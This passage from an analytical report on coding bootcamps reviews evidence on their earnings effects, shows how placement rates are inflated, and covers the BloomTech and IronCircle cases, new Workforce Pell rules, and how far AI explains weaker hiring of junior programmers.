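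Even with these advantages, the programme's annual return was only 2.5 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for ordinary education in the Netherlands. The employer paid €6,000 of the €7,000 fee, but the calculation also counted the earnings that participants gave up.

LaunchCode has the most evidence of any American school, and the results changed when researchers obtained better data. Its main course lasts 20 weeks, with evening classes and about 15 hours of work a week. It is meant to lead to a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks. In *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility*, Jabbari, Chun and colleagues (2025) combined the survey of applicants with their entrance exam scores. They assumed that a higher score affected later earnings only by getting people admitted. On that assumption, admission raised earnings by $9,296 a year and STEM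 employment by 21.7 percentage points. Brookings reports simpler differences from the survey of $4,283 and 8.7 points, less than half as large.

The assumption is doubtful because the exam tests problem-solving, and people who are good at that may earn more whether or not a school admits them. For this reason, Neilson and colleagues advise reading the LaunchCode results as correlations.

Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes*, repeated the analysis with pay records from a credit bureau. Applicants who got in earned $4,365 less than those who didn't after six months and $8,831 more after four years, though both estimates are only weakly significant. The study found no positive effect of admission on STEM employment. But it counted people as STEM workers if their employer was in professional and technical services, which includes receptionists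 at law firms and misses programmers at banks. This measure is too crude to show that LaunchCode produced no programmers.

The researchers also matched participants, grouped by how far they got in the programme, with similar applicants who were turned down. After four years, those who had completed only the course earned $3,375 a year more than their matches, and those who had also completed an apprenticeship earned $6,710 more. The $8,831 average estimate for admission includes dropouts, so it is odd that it exceeds the gain for people who completed every stage. The two methods weight people differently, which could explain the gap, but more likely the estimate based on exam scores reflects ability as well as training.

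The apprenticeship's advantage was much smaller in the pay records than in the survey. In the survey, people who had completed an apprenticeship reported an average income of $66,406, about $25,000 more than rejected applicants, while those who had completed only the course had no significant gain. Neither dataset is complete. The pay records cover only 2,141 of some 14,000 applicants, and successful graduates may have been more willing to answer a survey about their careers.

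Employers chose the apprentices, so even the smaller advantage partly reflects selection. One student told the researchers that classmates had been waiting perhaps five months for a placement, and another gave up waiting and found a job independently. The format of the course also affected how many students completed an apprenticeship. Chun, Mei and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* that students on LaunchCode's full-time course were about five times as likely to finish it as similar evening students, and about twelve times as likely to complete an apprenticeship.

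No study has used a lottery to compare a coding course with and without a guaranteed internship. The best randomised evidence that employers' involvement helps comes from broader job training. Jabbari and colleagues describe two American trials of programmes designed around the needs of local industries. The programmes raised employment and earnings in one trial, with 1,014 people at three organisations, and raised earnings three years later in the other, with 2,564 people at four. Per Scholas, a New York charity that prepares people for jobs in IT support, took part in both. Its students mostly learned to maintain computers and help users, so the trials are better evidence for the training method than for any estimate of how many programmers it produces.

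### How far the results apply now

Most of the students in these studies looked for work before AI could write useful code. The Medellín course ran in 2016, the last Dutch participants started in November 2018, and the Argentine and Colombian courses ran in 2019. Freund and colleagues expect AI to change what bootcamps teach more than it reduces the need for them, but none of the nine evaluations tests that prediction.

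The nearest evidence is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues. It compared people who took publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, but by about a quarter less than for other workers. Those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. The comparison wasn't randomised and covers all kinds of work, so it can't show what a programming course is worth in 2026. It suggests that retraining can raise earnings for people in exposed jobs, and that the most AI-intensive occupation isn't necessarily the best one to choose.

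The students were also unusual. The Dutch course required a degree, and most of the women in Argentina and Colombia had been to college and already had jobs. If AI makes learning easier, the new learners may include people who would have failed the entrance tests, and the trials provide no estimate for them. None of the nine studies compared good schools with bad ones.

### Counting the applicants whom graduates displace

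A course can help every one of its graduates without increasing the number of programmers at work. This happens when graduates get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people, which economists call displacement. If a displaced person is in a trial's control group, the trial counts the job twice, because employment rises by one in the treatment group and falls by one in the control group, although no job has been created.

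Suppose schools offer places to 10,000 people, and the rates of enrolment, completion and employment match those in the trial in Argentina and Colombia. About 7,000 people enrol and 6,000 finish. A few months later, 3,060 of the 10,000 have coding jobs. Without the offer, about 2,390 would have had such jobs, so the courses add about 670 people to the number working in coding.

The net addition from those 670 people depends on what employers do. In the earlier model of the two prices, each $1,000 fall in starting pay leads employers to hire 1,000 more beginners, while 1,000 other people stay out of programming. Adding 670 people willing to work at any given salary therefore lowers pay by $335. Employers then hire 335 more beginners in total, and 335 people who would have become programmers at the old salary do something else.

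| What employers do | Graduates added by the courses | Other beginners displaced | Net gain in programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone at the old salary | 670 | 0 | 670 |
| Hire more as pay falls, as in the model | 670 | 335 | 335 |
| Fill a fixed number of posts | 670 | 670 | 0 |

The schools could truthfully report 6,000 graduates in all three cases. In general, the share of additional graduates who increase the total is *h* / (*h* + *s*), where *h* is how many more beginners employers hire when pay falls by $1,000, and *s* is how many fewer people then want the jobs. If *h* were 250 instead of 1,000, the share would fall from a half to a fifth, and the net gain would be 134.

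670 is probably too low for bootcamps as a whole, because so many people in the control group found another course. The range of 14 to 18 points per person who enrols gives about 1,000 to 1,270 additional people, or 500 to 635 after displacement in the middle case.

The trial's results imply between 0.11 and 0.21 additional people in coding jobs for each person who finished, before any displacement. At those rates, the roughly 85,000 people who graduated from North American bootcamps between 2013 and 2019 would represent about 9,500 to 18,000 additional developers, at most about 1 per cent of today's American developer workforce. American students who paid full price during a hiring boom may have done better than the trial's rates suggest. But the first LaunchCode study's estimate of 21.7 percentage points, which is probably too high, is only just above the top of the trial's range.

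Displacement may be greatest in the programmes with the best results. An employer that sets aside ten posts for apprentices from one school may simply hire ten fewer beginners from elsewhere. But the Dutch technology companies that helped design Make IT Work were struggling to find qualified staff at the time, and some of them might otherwise have left the posts empty. Measuring displacement would require a trial that offered many places in some cities and few in others, then followed the untrained applicants in both. If those applicants did worse in the cities with more graduates, the difference would show how many of them the graduates had displaced.

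## Judging placement claims and certificates

Few schools have taken part in a controlled study, so forecasters usually have to start from the placement rates that schools publish. A placement rate is the share of a course's students reported to have found relevant work by a set date. It can't measure how many would have found that work without the course, and a school can raise it substantially by choosing which students to count.

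### How a placement rate is built and bent

Suppose 100 people enrol on a course and 70 finish. The school counts 60 of the 70 as looking for work. Six months later 42 of them have relevant jobs, including six who work as teaching assistants at the school.

| Jobs counted | People counted | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 60 job-seeking graduates | 70% |
| All 42 | 70 graduates | 60% |
| 36 with other employers | 70 graduates | 51% |
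| 36 with other employers | 100 people who enrolled | 36% |

The last row is the most useful for forecasting entrants, because enrolment is the first number a forecaster learns. Teaching assistant jobs are a poor guide to demand for programmers, since a school needs assistants only while new students keep enrolling. But leaving them out slightly understates how many students become programmers, because some assistants will move on to software jobs.

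The school could raise its placement rate well above 70 per cent without saying anything false about any student. Suppose eight of the 18 job-seekers without relevant jobs don't answer its emails, and five others have had a short internship or some freelance work. If the school drops the eight from the count and treats the five as placed, its rate is 47 out of 52, or 90 per cent.

Bootcamps calculated their placement rates differently, as International Business Times found in early 2016 when it compared the claims of several well-known schools. General Assembly advertised 99 per cent placement but no completion rate. Turing School's 98 per cent applied only to the 71 per cent of students who completed the course, so at most 70 per cent of those who enrolled had found jobs. App Academy's 98 per cent counted only full-time developer jobs but allowed graduates a year to find one, while Wyncode's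 90 per cent included internships and part-time work but allowed only three months. Readers therefore can't tell from these rates whether App Academy or Wyncode did better.

A forecaster can make such claims comparable by multiplying three shares: students who finish, finishers whom the school counts as job-seeking, and job-seekers who get relevant jobs. In the example, 0.70 × 0.86 × 0.70 gives 42 per cent of students, or 36 per cent after subtracting the school's own hires. A forecaster can't use a placement rate from a school that won't disclose all three shares.

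### Attempts at a common standard

In March 2015, ten leading bootcamps promised the White House that they would publish audited results every year in a standard form. Almost a year later, only Flatiron School in New York had done so. Cost does little to explain this, since Flatiron's chief executive said an audit cost less than $5,000. The schools could not agree on whom to count, and several told International Business Times that each school wanted the definition that made its own results look best. One dispute was over graduates hired by their own school, a group that included an executive at Hack Reactor's parent company.

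A placement rate can mislead applicants even when an audit has confirmed that the jobs exist. Flatiron's audited report gave a placement rate of 98 per cent for 2015, but only 58 per cent had full-time salaried positions. The report made the difference clear, but the school's advertising used the higher figure. Johnson (2017), in *Who's Holding Coding Bootcamp Accountability Accountable?*, explains that the advertised 98.5 per cent included freelancers, contractors and people employed for less than 12 weeks. In October 2017 Flatiron agreed to pay $375,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had misled applicants and operated without a licence. According to Flatiron, the attorney general found nothing wrong with the underlying data.

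A more serious attempt began in March 2017 with the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR). Its founders included Skills Fund, which lent money to bootcamp students and so had a financial interest in knowing who found work. EdSurge's *New Reporting Agency Aims to Track Coding School Outcomes and Standards* (2017) listed 17 participating organisations at the launch. Higher Ed Dive reported that in CIRR's first results, for the first half of 2016, 92 per cent of students graduated and 80 per cent found jobs in their field. These schools had volunteered to publish, so their average was probably better than the industry's.

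The rules in CIRR's *Standards and Implementation* (2024) close most of the loopholes in the worked example. Schools must ask students around the start of the course whether they want a new job, and send the answers to an auditor. A school can't later relabel a graduate who wanted a job as "not job-seeking" because the search went badly. If all ten missing graduates in the example had wanted jobs, the school would have to report 60 per cent instead of 70. It would also have to record any graduates it hired itself.

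Some weaknesses remain. Anyone who leaves before the full-refund deadline isn't counted as enrolled. A freelance or part-time job counts as work in the field after 150 hours, which is less than four weeks of full-time work, although schools must list such jobs separately. Schools publish their results in February but don't have to submit the audited version until December, so applicants may rely on unaudited figures for most of a year.

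CIRR also changed its time limit just as hiring weakened. For the 2022–2023 reporting period, it let schools count jobs found within either 180 or 360 days, according to its *Real Data From Schools Committed to Transparency*. A full year gives a more complete picture, but a school's 360-day rate can't be lower than its 180-day rate. Anyone comparing 2021 with 2023 could mistake the effect of the longer limit for a recovery in hiring.

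The larger problem was that schools could leave. In October 2017, CIRR had 13 member bootcamps out of nearly 100 in the industry, and one member, Epicodus, had reported that another 25 wanted to join. By January 2026, CIRR's home page, *Make data-driven education decisions*, presented only three schools. Some members had closed by then, but schools also tend to leave a voluntary standard when their results turn bad, which is when forecasters most need the data.

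### BloomTech's two sets of figures

BloomTech, founded in San Francisco in 2017 as Lambda School, is a rare case in which outsiders can compare a school's advertising with its private figures. The comparison comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2024), which ended the federal regulator's case against the school and its chief executive, Austen Allred. Both accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

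| Period | Advertised placement | Private figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 86% within six months | About 50%, reported to investors |
| From 2019 | At least 71% | About 50%, reported to investors |
| 2020 graduates, in the first half of 2021 | At least 71% | About 30% |

A forecaster who applied the advertised 71 per cent to the 2020 graduates would have predicted more than twice as many placements as there were. Allred also tweeted that one group of students had reached 100 per cent placement, and later admitted in a private message that the group had one member. BloomTech's report on its 2021 results gave a rate of 90 per cent, but excluded the 37 per cent of graduates it classed as not looking for work. Including them would have lowered the rate to about 57 per cent.

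Most BloomTech students paid through income share agreements, and the school signed more than 11,000 of them between 2017 and 2023. Until 2022, the usual terms required graduates to pay 17 per cent of their pre-tax income once they earned at least $50,000 a year in a related job. Payments stopped after 24 months or $30,000, whichever came first, and the contract expired after five years.

A graduate earning $50,000 would pay $17,000 in total, less than the usual upfront price of $20,000. Anyone earning more than about $59,000 would pay more than that price, and payments reached the $30,000 cap at a salary of about $88,000. Graduates who completed their payments paid about $24,000 on average. The contracts were also riskier than BloomTech's promise of "no debt" suggested, because the full $30,000 became due at once if a graduate missed one payment or failed to report a change in income.

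BloomTech sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, even though it told applicants, "We don't get paid until you do." It kept the money whether or not the student ever found a job. These sales brought in far more than graduates' payments on the agreements it still held.

Investors saw more accurate figures than the ones advertised to students, and the price they paid for the agreements was a clue to the placement rate. If 86 per cent of students had gone on to pay $24,000 each, an agreement would have returned about $20,600 on average, and investors would have been unlikely to get it for half that. At 50 per cent the average return is $12,000, which is much closer to what investors paid once they allowed for dropouts, defaults and the wait.

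Even a school that kept every agreement would have only a weak incentive to help each student. Suppose teaching one more student online costs $5,000 and only 30 per cent of students ever pay the $24,000. Each new student still brings in $7,200 on average, so the school gains by enrolling more people, although most won't get the job they came for. BloomTech acknowledged internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them.

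BloomTech was an extreme case and doesn't justify cutting every school's claims in half. It also recruited people with fewer advantages than most bootcamp students, and nearly half had no degree or professional accreditation. But the same incentive exists wherever a school earns more from enrolment than from placement. The order banned BloomTech from consumer lending and cancelled some students' agreements. The fines were small, at $64,235 for the company and $100,000 for Allred, partly because of what they could afford.

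### IronCircle and the borrowed name

IronCircle, which also traded as HackerUSA and ThriveDX, sold online cybersecurity courses under the names of more than 20 universities. It went into liquidation in June 2026. Butrymowicz (2026), in *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt*, interviewed more than 35 former students and employees and found that the company regularly charged as much as $18,900. Christopher Collins, a former truck driver, noticed problems with his course before he lost access to it in June, but he had stayed, partly because he thought the University of Central Florida's name gave it legitimacy.

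IronCircle's course at North Carolina State University cost $17,800 and took nine months. One sales representative sent texts as "Camilo NC State", and the university's name appeared throughout the course materials. Government Technology's *Students Voice Concerns Over NC State Cyber Program* quotes a student, Maarja Raudsepp, who chose the course because she trusted the university. NC State took a share of the revenue and said it had reviewed the curriculum, instructors and marketing. IronCircle denied using high-pressure sales tactics or promising anyone a job.

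A university's name reassures applicants because they assume the university would not risk its reputation on a bad course. It reassures employers mainly because the university chose its students carefully and then examined them for years. A separate company can teach a course under the university's name, and sell it by phone, without that selection or those years of exams. The university may also be slow to notice problems, since it earns money from enrolment and most complaints go to the company.

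According to figures from NC State, 1,523 people had enrolled since 2021, and IronCircle reported that 349 of them had found employment, a rough placement rate of 23 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because some of the others were still studying or had jobs the company didn't know about. But the share who entered cybersecurity could be lower, because the figure doesn't seem to be limited to jobs in that field. Calculated the same way, the rate in the worked example is 42 per cent with the school's own hires and 36 per cent without them.

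Students expected a voucher for the CompTIA Security+ exam, which employers across the industry recognise, but then learned that they would be preparing for a certificate that IronCircle had created and examined itself. IronCircle said that every eligible student who asked for a voucher received one. Raudsepp recalled that reviewers laughed at her CV when she took it to a review session at a hacking conference.

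IronCircle didn't train programmers, but 2U's boot camps used university names in a similar way. A trusted name can keep enrolment up after job prospects have worsened, so enrolment on such courses is a late indicator of demand for beginners. After the closure, UNLV, one of the partner universities, told students it was developing a replacement course that it would teach and support alone.

### What employers make of short credentials

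The best-known comparison of bootcamp and university graduates came from Triplebyte, a San Francisco company that matched programmers with employers. In 2016 it compared the technical interviews of 100 bootcamp graduates with those of about 150 people with computer science degrees. The bootcamp graduates did as well or better at practical programming and designing web systems (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Can 'Coding Bootcamps' Fix The Shortage of Engineers?*). They did much worse on algorithms and on questions that require understanding how a computer works. Triplebyte concluded that the bootcamp graduates had the skills for most junior jobs.

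The comparison is weaker than it looks. Triplebyte asked candidates about their education only after they had passed its technical interview, so it couldn't tell how many from each bootcamp had failed. If the two groups compared had also passed first, they were the best of each kind, and the typical bootcamp graduate may have been much further behind. Triplebyte also made its money by finding good candidates whom others had missed.

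A fairer test of a credential is to send employers applications that differ only in that credential. Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016) did this in *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, using fictitious CVs for business and health jobs. A business degree from a for-profit online college drew 22 per cent fewer callbacks than one from an unselective public university. For-profit credentials also drew fewer callbacks for health jobs, except where the job required an outside check such as an occupational licence. Programming has no such licence, so employers have only the school's own account of what a bootcamp certificate means.

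Short certificates do have some value, though. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The Value of Non-traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had completed technology or business courses on Coursera, an online course platform. They encouraged a random group to share their certificates on LinkedIn. A year later, people in that group were about 6 per cent more likely to report a new job. This is a relative increase on a modest starting rate, not a rise of six percentage points, and most of the learners lived in developing countries and had no degree. The experiment measures how much people who have already earned a certificate benefit from displaying it, but not what would happen if everyone displayed theirs.

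Many employers have also announced that they no longer require degrees, which should help people with short credentials. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study for the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, found that in jobs that had dropped the requirement, the share of new hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Across the American economy, the change affected fewer than one hire in 700. A forecaster should therefore give such announcements little weight until hiring records show a change. They also matter less for most bootcamps, because the typical student already has a degree.

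### Why certificates lose value

A certificate is useful to an employer only if people who can do the job are more likely to have it than people who can't. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants can do a job. The certificate is hard to get, and 18 of those 30 have it, along with seven of the other 70. An employer who picks a certificate holder has a 72 per cent chance of finding someone capable.

Now suppose that schools expand and relax their standards, so that 27 of the capable applicants and 42 of the others have the certificate. The chance that an applicant with the certificate is capable falls to 39 per cent, barely better than the 30 per cent from picking at random. Applicants without it are worse off too, because only 10 per cent of them are now capable, down from 16 per cent. People may therefore feel more pressure to get a certificate just as it becomes less useful, so rising enrolment doesn't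 prove that employers value it.

A certificate can also lose its value without changing. An employer might have time for ten interviews and prefer computer science graduates. If only four of them apply during a boom, bootcamp graduates get the other six interviews, but if 40 apply during a slump, bootcamp graduates get none. Placement rates from a boom are therefore a bad guide to a slump, since a fairly small change in the number of applicants can cost bootcamp graduates most of their chances. The electronic data processing schools of the 1960s faced the same problem.

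### What AI does to portfolios and tests

Bootcamp graduates have relied on portfolios to make up for weak certificates. A portfolio was informative because someone who couldn't program would struggle to produce one. AI removes much of that difficulty, since a beginner can now get a working web application from a model without understanding the code. The portfolio then becomes like the easier certificate in the example, because many more people have one and it provides less information about each of them.

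The clearest evidence of this effect comes from written applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short projects. Before language models arrived, clients would pay noticeably more for workers who had tailored their proposals to the job, but afterwards they would not. The researchers then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information about ability. Clients in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These percentages depend on how the market was simulated, and a proposal takes less work than a portfolio, but the reasoning applies to anything that AI can produce for an applicant with little effort.

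Take-home tests, in which applicants solve a programming problem in their own time, have the same weakness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to redesign one of its own tests several times. Hume (2026) reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Claude Opus 4 outperformed most human applicants within the same time limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them. The company eventually switched to unusual puzzles that look less like ordinary work. This was a difficult test for specialists, so typical tests for beginners probably became easy for AI earlier.

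Employers can respond by watching applicants work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview. Supervised interviews restore some of the lost information, but they may hurt bootcamp graduates, because they often involve the algorithm problems on which Triplebyte's candidates did worst. Interviews also take staff time, so employers still need a way to choose whom to invite. If portfolios no longer help them choose, they will probably rely more on degrees, referrals and previous paid work in programming, which career changers are least likely to have.

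AI may therefore increase the number of people who can program while reducing the share of them who can prove it. A forecast that applies an old placement rate to a new group of learners would miss this, even if the old rate was accurate. Internships and paid trials should lose less of their value as evidence of skill because employers see the work directly, but their number depends on how many beginners employers will supervise.

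### Federal grants for short courses

Since July 2026, American students have been able to use Pell grants, the main federal grants for students on low incomes, for some courses of at least eight but fewer than 15 weeks. The rules are in the Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026). A course must also have between 150 and 599 hours of teaching. A 14-week bootcamp is within the hours limit at 40 hours a week (560 hours) but not at 45 (630 hours).

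Many bootcamps still can't take part on their own, because the course must belong to a college already eligible for federal aid, and the state's governor must approve it. The college can outsource at most a quarter of the course, unless it is part of a registered apprenticeship, so an arrangement like IronCircle's would not qualify. But people who already have a bachelor's degree, as most bootcamp students do, can receive the grant.

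To stay eligible, a course needs a completion rate and a placement rate of at least 70 per cent each. States will calculate placement from administrative data such as wage records, which are much harder to bend than a school's survey. The rule lets colleges leave out only students who die, become too ill to work, go to prison or are called up for military service. "Not looking for work" isn't on the list. The worked example gives these results:

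| Test | Worked example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% complete the course | 70 of 100 | Just passes |
| At least 70% have any job, up to 2028–29 | 42 of 70, plus graduates in other jobs | Passes if seven more have any job |
| At least 70% have a relevant or comparable job, from 2029–30 | 42 of 70, or 60% | Fails |
| The same test if teaching assistants don't count | 36 of 70, or 51% | Fails |

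The school that advertised 70 per cent would therefore fail the permanent test. To pass, it would need 49 graduates in suitable jobs, or 82 per cent of the 60 it counts as job-seeking. Until that test takes effect, the school could pass by also counting seven graduates who work in shops or restaurants.

The table assumes that the temporary placement test covers only graduates, which is how the trade news site HR Dive describes it. The temporary rule refers to students employed after "exiting the program", whereas the permanent version refers to those who complete it successfully. If states also counted dropouts, the school would need 70 of its 100 students to be employed.

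The rule also limits tuition to "value-added earnings", defined as graduates' median earnings, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 per cent of the poverty line for a single person, or $22,590 in 2024. Leaving aside the price adjustment, a course charging the bootcamp average of $14,142 would need median earnings of at least $36,732. The average bootcamp student already earned about $44,600 before enrolling, so a course could pass this test without raising anyone's pay. Grant recipients will tend to have lower incomes than that, which makes the test harder for their schools to pass, but the test still doesn't measure how much a course raises earnings. The earnings of students who finish in 2026–27 also won't affect a course's eligibility until 2030–31.

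The Department expects about 187,000 people a year to receive the new grants, across all subjects. If 5 per cent of them chose programming courses that barely met both thresholds, about 9,350 would enrol, 6,500 would finish and 4,600 would have jobs. Those 6,500 would be a little over a third of the 18,027 bootcamp graduates Eggleston counted in 2019. Colleges will also have a reason to admit people who are likely to find work even without the course, which would raise placement without adding as many programmers.

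The data may be the most valuable result for forecasters, since states will have to calculate placement for every approved course in broadly the same way. When a job in a shop stops counting as a placement, around 2029–30, placement rates could fall sharply even if employers hire as many beginners as before. The Department can let individual states use the old definition for another year, so the change may not happen everywhere at once.

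## Separating AI from the other causes of weak junior hiring

Hiring of junior programmers began to weaken in 2022, when AI could do little of their work, so other causes must have contributed. Some may reverse. If high interest rates caused the fall, hiring should recover as rates come down, but if AI caused it, better AI will probably reduce hiring further.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) reports that software postings on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and have been mostly flat since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but coding agents that could finish substantial tasks on their own arrived only in 2025, after most of the fall in postings.

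### What else changed around 2022

| Cause | When | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| End of pandemic over-hiring | Hiring peaked in early 2022 | A fall back to the earlier trend, then stability, mainly at technology companies |
| Higher interest rates | Rising from March 2022, lower since their peak | A fall in all jobs at companies that depend on borrowing or investors, then a recovery |
| Tax treatment of software costs | From 2022, reversed in July 2025 | A fall for developers of all ages, largest at first |
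| Offshoring and remote work | From 2020 | A fall in jobs that people can do from anywhere, whether or not AI can do them |
| More graduates | Throughout the 2010s and early 2020s | Higher unemployment and lower pay, but more young people in work |
| Visa rules | From 2025 | Worse prospects for foreign graduates only |
| AI | Early tools in 2021, capable agents in 2025 | A fall where AI replaces workers' tasks, growing as AI improves |

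The effects of over-hiring and higher interest rates are hard to tell apart because both affected the same companies in the same months. Software companies had hired to meet pandemic demand, some of which disappeared when people went back to shops and offices. Crane and Soto mention that advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022. Higher interest rates then made it harder for companies to keep staff they didn't yet need.

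The tax change is less well known. Until 2022, an American company could deduct its developers' salaries from its profits in the year it paid them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years and could take only a tenth in the first. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would have made no profit but owed 21 per cent tax on $900,000, or $189,000. The burden shrank each year as older deductions accumulated, and in July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. The rule also applied to senior developers' salaries, so it doesn't explain why beginners would suffer more.

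A rise in the number of graduates can explain high unemployment but not falling employment. If the 7.1 per cent unemployment rate that Hollingsworth and Forster give applied to all 362,000 recent computing graduates they count, about 25,700 would have been out of work. With 3 per cent fewer graduates and the same number of jobs, the rate would have been 4.2 per cent. The number of graduates had tripled over the previous decade, so an excess of 3 per cent is plausible. But extra graduates should also have lowered pay and increased the number of young people working in software.

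The new visa rules came too late to explain the drop in hiring in 2022 and 2023. They do make the current market worse for foreign graduates, partly because many of the smaller companies now recruiting have no staff experienced in sponsoring work visas, as Samir Khuller, who chairs Northwestern's computer science department, told Hollingsworth and Forster.

AI can also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work. Hollingsworth and Forster report that large employers such as Amazon are cutting staff while their spending on AI accelerates. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres could start hiring again when construction slows, but a company that now uses AI to write its code has less reason to. Most studies of AI and jobs would count both reductions in hiring as effects of AI.

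### The payroll evidence

Researchers separate these causes mainly by choosing whom to compare. Comparing young and experienced workers in the same occupation controls for anything that affects the whole occupation equally. Comparing young people across occupations controls for a general slump in youth hiring. Comparing workers within a company controls for problems specific to that company, and comparing companies tests whether hiring falls at those that adopt AI.

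*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other employers. It follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or assist with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 per cent.

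The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Departures fell both in jobs exposed to AI and in less exposed ones. A hiring slump is especially bad for people finishing a course, who need to be hired, while those hired earlier mostly keep their jobs.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to automate a task or to help them do it themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of automating use in their occupation. They found no such association for use that helps people do the task themselves, and the decline was smaller among older workers. Higher interest rates or a tax rule would not obviously produce that pattern.

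Age is an imperfect stand-in for experience, however. Most bootcamp students are changing careers, so a graduate in a first programming job may be 30. The payroll study would group that person with developers of the same age who started at 22. For workers aged 26 to 30, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was about 5 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The study may therefore understate how much harder it has become for career changers to enter the field.

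### Critics and replies

Critics responded as soon as the study first appeared in August 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling for how strongly each occupation had reacted to earlier rate changes. The estimated gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But they acknowledge that their measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries. It could miss the effect of rates on software companies that relied on investors' money. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

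The researchers also excluded technology companies and computing occupations, and the results stayed almost the same. A slump in technology therefore can't explain the whole pattern, which includes customer service and other office work. It also means the 19 per cent isn't an estimate for programmers. AI could have reduced youth employment across exposed occupations while over-hiring caused most of the extra decline in software.

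Controlling for education changes the estimate more than any other control. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halved the gap from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Alternatively, AI may be good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Nobody yet knows which explanation is right, so it is better to treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

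Part of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022 it was back to its 2018–19 level, and it then fell about 17 points further. The end of over-hiring can explain the return to the 2018–19 level, but it can't easily explain the further drop.

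Another objection is that the companies in the sample are larger than average, and few have under ten employees. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two figures are much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the discrepancy matters less for them than for the labour market as a whole.

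In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their revised study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also admit that their estimates that allow for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they process the data, though they still point in the same direction. Earlier versions of the study used those estimates for their headline figures of 13 and then 16 per cent. The current figure of 19 per cent comes from a simpler comparison that needs no statistical model but doesn't remove the effect of companies' own troubles.

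Researchers disagree about how much of the weakness in junior hiring remote work explains. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their method as closely as they could on the payroll records and still found the link. They also found it in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Neither offshoring nor remote work is likely to be the whole explanation, but both could matter a good deal in software, which is unusually easy to do from anywhere.

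Other American data broadly support the age pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of government records by Tucker, of the US Census Bureau. It found less hiring of young people in industries exposed to AI and only a limited role for interest rates. A study by Anthropic found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14 per cent less likely to find work in exposed jobs, but Digital Applied (2026) notes that the result was only marginally significant. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) describes graduates taking jobs in shops and restaurants instead of the office work they had studied for. They wanted the office jobs, which suggests that employers' demand fell, but it doesn't show why.

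### Why a general hiring slowdown hits beginners hardest

The number of juniors can fall faster than the number of seniors even if employers don't prefer experienced workers. Suppose a company has 100 junior and 300 senior programmers. Each year it promotes 30 juniors and hires 30 new ones. It also hires 20 seniors from outside, and 50 seniors leave, so both groups stay the same size.

Now the company halves all its hiring. A year later it has 85 juniors, a fall of 15 per cent, and 290 seniors, a fall of 3 per cent. The junior group shrinks faster because only hiring refills it, while the senior group also gains people through promotion. Anyone who compared the two groups might conclude that the company had cut junior hiring more than senior hiring, when it had halved both.

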